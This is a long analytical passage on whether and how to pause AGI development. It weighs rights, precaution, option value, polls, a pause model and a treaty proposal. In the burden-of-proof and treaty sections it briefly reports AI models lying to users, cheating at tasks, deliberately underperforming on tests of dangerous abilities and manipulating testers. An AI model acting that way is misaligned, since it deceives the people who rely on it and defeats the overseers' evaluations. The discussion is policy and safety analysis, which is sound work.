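Many people who accept the distinction would reject this whole calculation. They don't think a surgeon may kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs, or even fifty. They believe a person's right not to be killed limits what others may do for a greater total benefit, and that only his consent can remove that limit.

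The distinction between causing harm and allowing it gives less support to a government that bans AGI than to a company that decides not to build it. A man who holds back a lifeguard does more than let a swimmer drown. But it can be right to stop a rescuer who endangers other people, such as one who drives an ambulance through a crowded market. A ban is defensible on the same grounds if AGI is dangerous. If developers could show that AGI was safe, this defense would fail, and the government would be wrongly blocking a rescue.

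The cure also doesn't exist yet. Patients have a weaker claim to a medicine that somebody might invent than to one that already exists, but they do have some claim. If a government closed a laboratory a week before it finished a vaccine, it would owe the people who then died of the disease a good explanation. How much a government that delays AGI owes the people who die in the meantime depends on how likely AGI was to save them.

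### Whose complaint is strongest?

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), whether an act is right depends on whether it follows rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People object to a rule on their own behalf, so many small complaints don't simply add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint. Contractualism therefore fits well with the view that nobody should have to die so that others can be slightly better off.

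Contractualists disagree about how to apply the test to risks. Suppose a medicine would give 999 of a town's 1,000 people five extra years of life and kill the other one, and nobody can tell beforehand who that will be. Some contractualists consider each person's prospects before the medicine is given, and on this view everyone has good reason to accept it. Others consider the complaints of those who end up losing. On their view, the person killed could reject the rule that allowed the medicine, because that person lost perhaps 40 years, far more than anyone else gained.

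The next table compares launching AGI today with waiting ten years, for a healthy person of 20 and for a woman of 80 whose yearly chance of death is 5%. The assumed risk that the launch kills everyone is 20% today and, because of research, about 7% in ten years.

| Person and choice | Chance that the launch kills them | Chance of dying before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20, launch today | 20% | 0% |
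| Aged 20, wait ten years | 7% | 1% |
| Aged 80, launch today | 20% | 0% |
| Aged 80, wait ten years | 4% | 40% |

Waiting lowers the young person's total chance of death from 20% to 8% and raises the old woman's from 20% to 44%. If both kinds of death count equally, and a successful AGI would give both people the same long life, her complaint against waiting is about twice as strong as the young person's complaint against launching. A contractualist would then have to side with her, even though far more people are young than over 80.

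The answer changes if being killed by a launch is worse than dying of natural causes while others make AGI safer. If a natural death during the wait counts less than about 70% as much as being killed by the launch, the young person has the stronger complaint. If it counts less than about 40% as much, the old woman has no complaint, because waiting also makes the launch less likely to kill her. Contractualists therefore can't settle the question without first deciding how much the difference between doing and allowing harm matters.

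Judging a policy by the complaints of those who lose from it gives stranger results. If we ignore how likely a complaint is to arise, we must forbid almost everything. A plane might crash onto someone who never flies, and his death would outweigh any passenger's convenience. But if we count only complaints that are certain to arise, we must choose a coin flip that could kill everyone over one certain death. Counting this way also makes launching AGI look better than it should, because a launch might leave no losers, while hundreds of millions of people are sure to die during a ten-year wait, some of whom AGI might have saved.

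The sensible course is to weight each possible complaint by its probability. This gives results close to those of judging by people's prospects, but still allows extra weight for the worst losses.

### Is it hypocritical to refuse?

Decker argues that anyone whose ethics rests on duties and rights would find it hard to oppose AGI "without hypocrisy", because people constantly impose risks of death on each other. They drive to work, pass on influenza in conversation, and might catch a disease while playing outside that wipes out humanity. Risking other people's lives therefore can't always be wrong. Decker adds that anyone who argues about which risks are too high has conceded that consequences decide the matter.

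Häggström agrees that nobody can avoid all risk. He wouldn't object if the taxi driver tried something with a $10^{-30}$ chance of killing the passengers. Even crossing a street could set off a chain of events that ends in a world catastrophe, as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo did in 1914. He concludes that we have to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable risks.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction from AI that a person would accept. He puts his own at 2%, because AI might also save us from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but he believes the current risk is well into double-digit percentages and far too high. He adds that a 2% limit wouldn't protect us if it applied separately to every new model, because after 35 releases, each with an independent 2% risk, humanity would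 more likely be extinct than alive.

Someone can draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable risks without being a consequentialist. The law lets people drive sober and forbids them to drive drunk, and a drunk driver can't escape punishment by showing that his errand was worth more than the risk. A believer in rights can say that we may impose small risks on one another because nearly everyone both imposes them and benefits from the practice. The risk from AGI is different because a few companies create it and everyone else can only bear it.

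The risk from launching AGI is also much larger than the risk from traffic. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. A single launch with a 2% risk of killing everyone would expose each person to as much danger as 130 years of traffic. People can respond to a crash by adding seat belts or redesigning the junction, but nobody would survive a failed launch to learn from it.

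This answers the charge of hypocrisy well, but it doesn't prove that building AGI is wrong. The possible benefits are also much larger than those of driving, and each death during a delay is irreversible for the person who dies. Decker is right that "it might kill people" can't be the whole argument.

### Should bad forecasts count for more?

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason for caution that doesn't depend on adding up benefits. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in English in 1984, he argued that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, we should give more weight to the bad ones. People can recover from missing an improvement, but they may not recover from a disaster as large as such a technology could cause. Jonas accepted that a person may gamble with his own life and sometimes with other people's interests, but thought that nobody may gamble with the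 existence of humanity.

Jonas did allow a statesman to risk his whole nation to save it from destruction, but not to improve a tolerable situation. People disagree about which kind of risk AGI would be. Bostrom's surgery analogy presents ageing as a fatal disease and AGI as the rescue. But ageing kills individuals and leaves humanity in existence, so on Jonas's principle it is hard to see how curing it could justify a risk of extinction. Preventing a likely nuclear war or engineered pandemic would be a better justification.

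The precautionary principle is a more familiar version of this idea. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) uses a strong form of it, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions against serious or irreversible harm.

The usual objection to the precautionary principle, pressed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that precautions create risks too. Banning a pesticide may expose people to the disease it controlled. Delaying AGI could also cause serious and irreversible harm, since people will die during the wait and humanity will face other dangers without AGI's help. If the principle forbids every act with a chance of grave harm, it forbids both launching AGI and delaying it.

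Defenders can avoid this by limiting the principle to catastrophes humanity could never recover from. Deaths from ageing would then not trigger it, but other threats to humanity's survival still would. If those threats carry a risk of about 0.1% a year and launching AGI today would carry a risk of 20%, precaution clearly favours waiting, as long as the delay makes AGI safer. It would favour launching if another catastrophe were close and AGI were likely to prevent it.

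Klotz thinks the best objection to his view is that greater intelligence could prevent extinction. He replies that no intelligent species has yet shown it can save itself, and that intelligence has so far created new dangers, such as nuclear war, faster than it has provided ways to control them.

### Who has to prove what?

Klotz would require those who want to build AGI to show that its risks are manageable. He describes the precautionary principle as a way of assigning this burden of proof, and doesn't ask for a ban.

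Klotz's own reason for this comes from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself. Klotz infers that the long-term value of general intelligence is unproven. He also infers that even an AGI that shared our goals might be dangerous, because any mind able to remake its surroundings can change them in ways it fails to predict.

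The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weak evidence. Klotz compares a single species with a group of related genera. He also picks lineages known for lasting long, when countless others without general intelligence died out. Humans are the only example of a technological species, and Klotz admits that 300,000 years is too short for firm conclusions.

The burden of proof doesn't depend on this argument, however. Drug companies have to provide evidence that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and aircraft makers have to do the same before their planes carry passengers. They generally bear this burden because they create the danger, know most about it and expect to profit. The same is true of AI companies. People are normally free to act without justifying themselves, but that freedom doesn't extend to endangering everyone else.

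Deciding how much proof to require is harder. Requiring developers to show that the risk is zero would amount to a permanent ban. Drug trials offer a more realistic precedent, but they begin with a few volunteers, and there may be no way to test a superintelligence on such a small scale. Häggström doubts that present tests could meet any serious standard. Testers can't cover every situation a model will encounter, a capable model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and a model able to manipulate people could manipulate the testers.

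Klotz also considers the AGI itself, which the debate about consent usually leaves out. If it could suffer, its creators would have duties to it like those of parents to a child, who also never agreed to exist. The creators might then have to show more than that humans would be safe.

### Who should decide?

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that humanity as a whole should decide deliberately whether to build highly capable, independent systems, because the decision would be irreversible. He objects to leaving that decision to a race between companies and nations.

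The most prominent demand of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement, given in full in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute now lists about 134,000 signatures.

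The statement would require that superintelligence be shown to be safe and that the public consent to it. Both conditions matter because people could support a superintelligence that kills them, or have their lives transformed against their will by a safe one. But the statement doesn't say how to measure public support, how much would be enough, or whether the public means Americans or everyone. It also makes the ban the default, so people who want AGI sooner have to win public support while those who want to wait don't.

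Polls suggest that this default is popular in the United States. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported a September 2023 poll by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) covers a larger survey, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separates two answers that the Future of Life Institute adds together. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) has the most recent results, from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

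| Poll | People surveyed | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Nobody should ever develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| | | Develop it only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable | 34% |
| | | Develop it "as quickly as possible" | 5% |
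| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% |
| | | Its development has been "about right" | 27% |
| | | It is moving "too slow" | 8% |

The two 64% figures come from different questions. In the institute's survey, the figure combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who want it once it is safe. Many supporters of AGI could choose the second answer. The AP-NORC poll asked about the pace of AI in general, so someone worried about losing their job to a chatbot could say "too fast" without having any view on superintelligence.

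The institute also organised the Statement and has an interest in the result. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but he counted everyone who didn't choose the fastest option as an opponent of racing. Still, the independent AP-NORC poll also found that a majority were uneasy about the pace.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults in September 2026. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought that the US must develop it faster than China and that it could lead to medical breakthroughs. They wanted to slow it down instead. Slowing AI down while developing it faster than China is hard, and people who want both haven't clearly consented to any particular policy.

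None of these questions describes the bargain that Bostrom analyses. A pollster could ask people whether they would accept a 5% chance that everyone dies in exchange for an even chance of living for centuries, and how many years they would wait to halve that risk. Until someone does, the polls are good evidence that Americans haven't agreed to a rapid launch, but weak evidence that they have agreed to the deaths a long delay might involve. The polls also cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population.

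### The old and the young

Bostrom's calculations imply that old or ill people should want AGI sooner than young, healthy people. American opinion leans slightly that way. Pointer reports that 70% of adults under 30 think AI is moving too fast, compared with 60% of those 60 or over. But most older people still want it to slow down, and CBS News found that views on AI don't closely follow age.

Older people may not believe that AGI would save them, or may care more about their grandchildren than about their own chances. Either way, it would be presumptuous to hurry AGI on their behalf when most of them say they want the opposite. But a woman of 80 who badly wants to live still has a complaint against delay, even if most people her age are content to wait.

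In medicine, we can often respect both the people who want to take a risk and the people who don't. Many countries let a dying patient try an unapproved drug, because she takes the risk herself. She can't try a superintelligence on the same terms, because everyone else would bear the risk too. That is a strong reason not to let her veto a delay, but the people it makes safer would still owe her something for what she loses.

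They could partly compensate older people by spending more on the diseases of old age in the meantime. Aguirre thinks that AI tools without the full combination of independence, generality and intelligence could transform medicine while people stay in control of them. If he is right, a government could delay AGI and still offer older people much of what they hoped to get from it. If progress is as slow as Bostrom expects, better care and treatment would make up for only a little of the loss, but no compensation at all would be possible after a launch that killed everyone.

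## Does uncertainty favour waiting, and can a wait be made to work?

Nobody could undo an AGI launch that killed everyone, but a government that delays AGI can usually reverse that decision the next year. Many people feel that this difference favours waiting when we don't know how dangerous AGI is. In a debate about wild land, economists worked out when that feeling is right.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. Their argument rests on option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Even someone who cares only about expected value, and so doesn't mind risk, should give up something to keep the choice open.

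### What a later decision is worth

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, presents the argument as a choice about a piece of land. The owner can build on it now, later or never, but she can't restore the land once she has built. She knows what a building would earn but not how much people will value the wild land in later years.

Suppose building now would earn 10 units this decade and 60 in the next. Land left wild would be worth nothing this decade and either 100 or 10 in the next, with equal probability. If she will learn nothing in the meantime, she should build now, because that is worth 70 in total, while leaving the land wild for good is worth 55 on average and building in ten years is worth 60.

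Now suppose she will know by the next decade how much people value the land. If she waits, she can keep it wild in the good case and build in the bad one, which is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times 100 + \tfrac12 \times 60 = 80.$$

Waiting is now better than building. The information is worthless to her if she has already built, because she can no longer act on it.

Launching AGI has the same structure if a failed launch is permanent and a delay would show whether the design is dangerous. Suppose a successful AGI is worth 100 units if people launch it today and 90 if they launch it in ten years. A failed launch is worth 0, and life without AGI is worth 40. The design has a 60% chance of being safe. Launching today is then worth 60, and launching blind in ten years is worth 54. But if ten years of testing would reveal which kind of design it is, people could launch a safe one and refuse a dangerous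 one, which is worth

$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 40 = 70.$$

In the earlier calculations of how long to wait, the benefit of waiting came mostly from research that lowers the risk. In this example the design never becomes safer, but people still gain 16 units over a blind launch just by finding out what they have built.

Mäler proves the result for all-or-nothing choices. If the owner can build on part of the land, the result needs further assumptions about how the benefits of each stage add up. It may also need these assumptions for AGI, since developers may release AGI in stages and learn from each one.

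### When there is no gain from waiting

According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental decisions, people gain nothing by waiting if they can't resolve their ignorance, and how much they gain if they can is an empirical question. So anyone who thinks we can't learn anything about AGI until it exists can't cite option value as a reason to wait.

The tests don't have to be perfect, however. The next table shows how the AGI example, in which launching today is worth 60, changes if one thing goes wrong with the wait. In the second row, a rival uses the wait to launch a hastier design that has only a 40% chance of being safe.

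| What goes wrong | Value of waiting | Waiting is still better if |
|---|---|---|
| Tests catch a dangerous design only with probability $d$ | $54 + 16d$ | $d$ is above 37.5% |
| A rival launches first with probability $r$ | $70 - 34r$ | $r$ is below 29% |
| The pause becomes permanent with probability $p$ | $70 - 30p$ | $p$ is below 33% |

Waiting does not keep the choice open in the second and third rows. If a rival launches AGI, the people who waited have lost their say. If the pause never ends, they have given up AGI when they meant only to postpone it.

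Waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies in the meantime. The woman of eighty has a 40% chance of dying within ten years. Suppose a successful AGI is worth 100 units to her and the rest of her ordinary life is worth 10. Launching today, with a 60% chance that the design is safe, is worth 60 to her. Waiting ten years is worth at most 46, even with perfect tests, because there is only a 36% chance that she survives and the design is safe. Either a delay or a failed launch could permanently deprive her of AGI's benefits, so she can't choose between them on irreversibility alone.

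AGI also differs from the land in how people get information about it. Mäler assumes that information arrives by itself, but somebody has to do the research that would show whether an AGI is safe. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. If he is right, stopping well before AGI exists would cut off most of the information people were waiting for.

### What an extra month buys

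The economist Li Gan (2026) tries to work out how much a pause would achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly all mental work. In Gan's model, a company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company divides it among serving customers, building stronger models and researching safety. The safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

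Danger has two sources in the model. Running the current model is dangerous for as long as it goes on, and training a stronger one adds further danger with each gain in ability. A pause removes the second kind while it lasts but not the first. If the company pauses for a short time and then carries on exactly as it would have done, each month of the pause reduces the total danger by

$$v = mA - w.$$

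Here $A$ is the danger still ahead, $m$ is the monthly rate at which research removes it, and $w$ is the danger of running the current model for a month. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard $H$, so the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

In the main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so $A$ starts at 1.386. A month of research removes 8.3% of the danger ahead, a continuous rate $m$ of 0.086. Running the first model for a month adds only 0.002. A short pause at the start therefore reduces the danger by $0.086 \times 1.386 - 0.002$, or about 0.117, per month.

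The benefit of pausing shrinks as development goes on, and after about month 16 a pause does more harm than good. By then the current model is very dangerous to run, and little future danger remains that new knowledge could reduce. Pausing stays worthwhile until month 16.7 if the company moves its research computers to safety work during the pause, but only until month 14.8 if it uses them all to serve customers.

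In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% figure is an assumption. The AI Futures Project had guessed that a system of independent risk assessments would reduce the risk to that level, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would have the same effect.

The model is more useful for checking whether a government can keep two promises at once. People who want to slow AI down often promise to limit the danger in any month and also to limit the delay, so that a rival doesn't overtake. Gan's scenario allows a monthly hazard of 4.9%, shared among three companies, and a delay of one year. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Each time a company halves the danger, it needs at least 2.9 months, even if it does nothing else, so the necessary research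 takes at least 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

In one near-optimal policy, the company spends the first year on safety research alone and then follows its original development plan a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the plan needs only an eighth of its computers instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. The company can keep both promises this way if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers would get nothing for 30 months but lose only 13% of the value they could have had over five years, because the later services are worth so much more.

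The monthly limit could still allow a high total risk. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, capping each company's risk of catastrophe at 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be almost 60%. A limit on the total risk across all companies and months would protect people better.

Gan also tests the idea that researchers learn more from a later pause. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive as the models improve, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies by the end. A 12-month pause then works best if it begins in month 9, when it reduces the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, only slightly more than the 45 for an immediate pause. If only one of these assumptions holds, pausing immediately is the company's best choice or almost as good.

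This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and pause once it exists, mainly because Bostrom and Gan disagree about how dangerous a finished system is while people study it. Bostrom assumes that developers can hold it back safely for months or years. In Gan's full-speed scenario, just running the final model for a month would carry about a 45% chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's plan is attractive if developers can keep a finished AGI securely contained; otherwise, they need to pause earlier, even if they learn less.

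None of these figures comes from measurements. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%. The model also treats the rival as a fixed deadline and assumes that the company obeys the rules. Still, it would be worth measuring how productive safety research is, because in the model a regulator who could rule out research less productive than the scenario assumes could keep both promises at a cost to customers of 4.1% over five years, instead of 13%.

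### The case for a halt lasting decades

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a wait of a year or two far too short. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. Their moral reason is that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." Governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

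Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on course to make a superintelligence share human goals before they build one. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from code that companies write line by line, and nobody can yet say with confidence why a model made a particular choice. Today's models still lie to users and cheat at their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect far harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

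Their case for a long halt rests on option value. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially or end before researchers had solved anything important. World leaders who prepare for a long halt can still end it early if the problem proves easy, but those who plan for a short one may be unable to extend it.

The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, and officials would have to approve and monitor runs above $10^{22}$. These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is above the threshold for a ban. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. People could go on using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised AI, such as software for self-driving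 cars.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, a ban Scher and colleagues regret but consider necessary. Better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, developers could match R1 within the legal limit after about 15 months. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until they were policing ordinary home computers. A single discovery can also push progress ahead of the trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled nearly two years of normal progress.

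They suggest several conditions for lifting the ban. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in aligning AI with human goals, and experts would have to agree that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the new systems carefully. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

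Scher and colleagues reject Bostrom's plan of pausing later. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the right moment may miss it. Once a dangerous model exists, officials have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another, which is much more intrusive. During the wait, chips spread and governments may build secret data centres. They also think relying on early AGIs to solve the problem quickly would be "an irresponsible gamble", because those AGIs might be unreliable.

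Bostrom answers the claim that a 10% risk is unacceptable by saying that "the baseline is not safe". People would keep dying during a halt, and humanity would still face other dangers. A 10% risk might be unacceptable to someone who could avoid it without giving anything up, but most people who are now old would die before a 30-year halt ended. Scher and colleagues mention the benefits that would be lost under their treaty, but they don't weigh the deaths during a halt against the risk.

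The treaty's success also depends on what people could learn during it. Safety researchers would have to work with models no more capable than the law allowed. If the hard problems appear only in much stronger systems, decades of work on weaker ones might leave them unsolved. Scher and colleagues recognise this difficulty in a related case, saying that more capable AGIs would be better at solving the problem but more dangerous to build. Whether a long halt is a good choice therefore depends on whether theory and present models can teach researchers most of what they need.

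### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most fall under four mechanisms. He describes how each might work but gives little evidence that it would.

One risk of a delay is displacement, where AI development moves somewhere worse. It might go underground, or to careless companies and uncooperative countries. A government might exempt its armed forces, and the work would continue with more secrecy and a greater focus on weapons. Countries that sign a treaty might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. The best evidence for displacement comes from estimates of how soon somebody else would catch up.

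| Who pauses | How soon somebody else would catch up |
|---|---|
| The leading company | A few months at most, according to Bostrom |
| The United States alone | About six months, according to Scher and colleagues |
| The United States and China, without enforcing the ban elsewhere | Probably a couple of years, according to Scher and colleagues |
| Nearly every country | Nobody openly, but a secret project might |

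These figures are rough. The AI Futures Project thinks the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped. A rival that catches up still has to develop superintelligence, and may become more cautious on the way. But the estimates suggest that no company or country could pause alone for as long as Scher and colleagues want.

A second danger is that developers store up computing power and better methods during the pause, then make a sudden leap when it ends. The computing used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If that trend and the improvement in methods both continued through a two-year pause, 16 times the computing and a 9-fold improvement in methods would make the first big training run afterwards about 144 times as effective as the last one before it. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't legally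 train with them, so the real leap should be smaller.

Such a leap isn't obviously bad. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the company then gets through the dangerous stages faster. But a pause in which nobody learns anything raises the risk if it starts after about month 13. The benefit of an early pause also depends on assuming that a given gain in ability is equally dangerous at any speed. If people need time to notice problems and adapt, a sudden leap could easily be worse than steady progress.

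Governments could also use the enforcement system for other purposes, and Bostrom fears a drift towards totalitarian rule. Officials would need extensive powers to enforce the proposed treaty. Intelligence agencies would search for chips, partly by tracking where electricity is used, and inspectors would work inside data centres. Investigators would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do the forbidden research.

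Scher and colleagues accept that someone could abuse these powers, but think that carrying on as now is more dangerous, because whoever builds an obedient superintelligence might hold unrivalled power. They estimate that one to ten people might control it. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Those controls haven't turned democracies into dictatorships, which is somewhat reassuring. But AI chips, unlike plutonium, are used throughout the economy, so the new inspectors would reach much further into ordinary life.

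The last of the four dangers is that the wait becomes permanent. Bostrom compares leaders to a swimmer who is resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, they think "not today", set a new date, and repeat this when it comes. The people in charge are also rarely very old or very ill, so each generation of leaders may have its own reasons to wait. Normally a competitor would end the delay by going ahead. A strict worldwide treaty would be effective because it removes competitors, but this would also make it hard to end.

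Some past pauses on technology were short, and others lasted decades. Biologists who stopped certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 resumed them under safety rules within about two years. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for about half a century. The biologists wanted to get back to work and had agreed on what would make the work safe, whereas few Americans had a strong interest in lifting the flight ban. AGI would have powerful supporters, which makes a permanent ban less likely, but experts don't yet agree on what would make it safe.

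Campaigns for a pause can also lose public trust. If governments pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If governments ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, the people who issued the warnings may lose credibility. But Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign might bring more money to safety research.

Measures against one of these dangers often make another worse. A company that pauses alone needs no inspectors, and its pause ends when a rival catches up, but it gains only months. A worldwide ban could last for decades, but it would need strict enforcement, and no competitor would force a decision about ending it. Bostrom describes a compromise for when American and Chinese projects are level and close to building something dangerous. Both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while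 inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

### Pacing in 2026

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about slowing AI by months. In August the AI Futures Project published several options for American regulators, which Gan summarises. Apart from the monthly cap on risk, regulators could order a temporary pause in improving the most capable models. They could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for building stronger models. Or they could limit companies to models at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow any intelligence explosion.

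Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By Gan's account, he argues that slower progress could allow a year or two for testing models, understanding how they work and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. He thinks today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, a year of delay now would achieve more than a year would have in 2020.

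Amodei wants time for safety research, and so do Scher and colleagues. But Amodei's argument depends on having strong models to help with the research, while Scher and colleagues want to stop before models can automate AI research, because by then it may be too late. An extra year or two might satisfy both if the safety research goes very well. If it goes badly, a company that slowed down without stopping will have a much more capable model and still won't have solved the safety problem.

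In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, and released the model in stages until November. The episode shows that a leading developer can delay a release when it sees a danger, although OpenAI gave up little income by waiting because GPT-2 wasn't for sale. It is much weaker evidence about a long delay. A company that withholds one model can still earn money from its older ones and release a safer version later. Under the proposed treaty, it would have to stop building stronger models for years and trust that its rivals had done the same.
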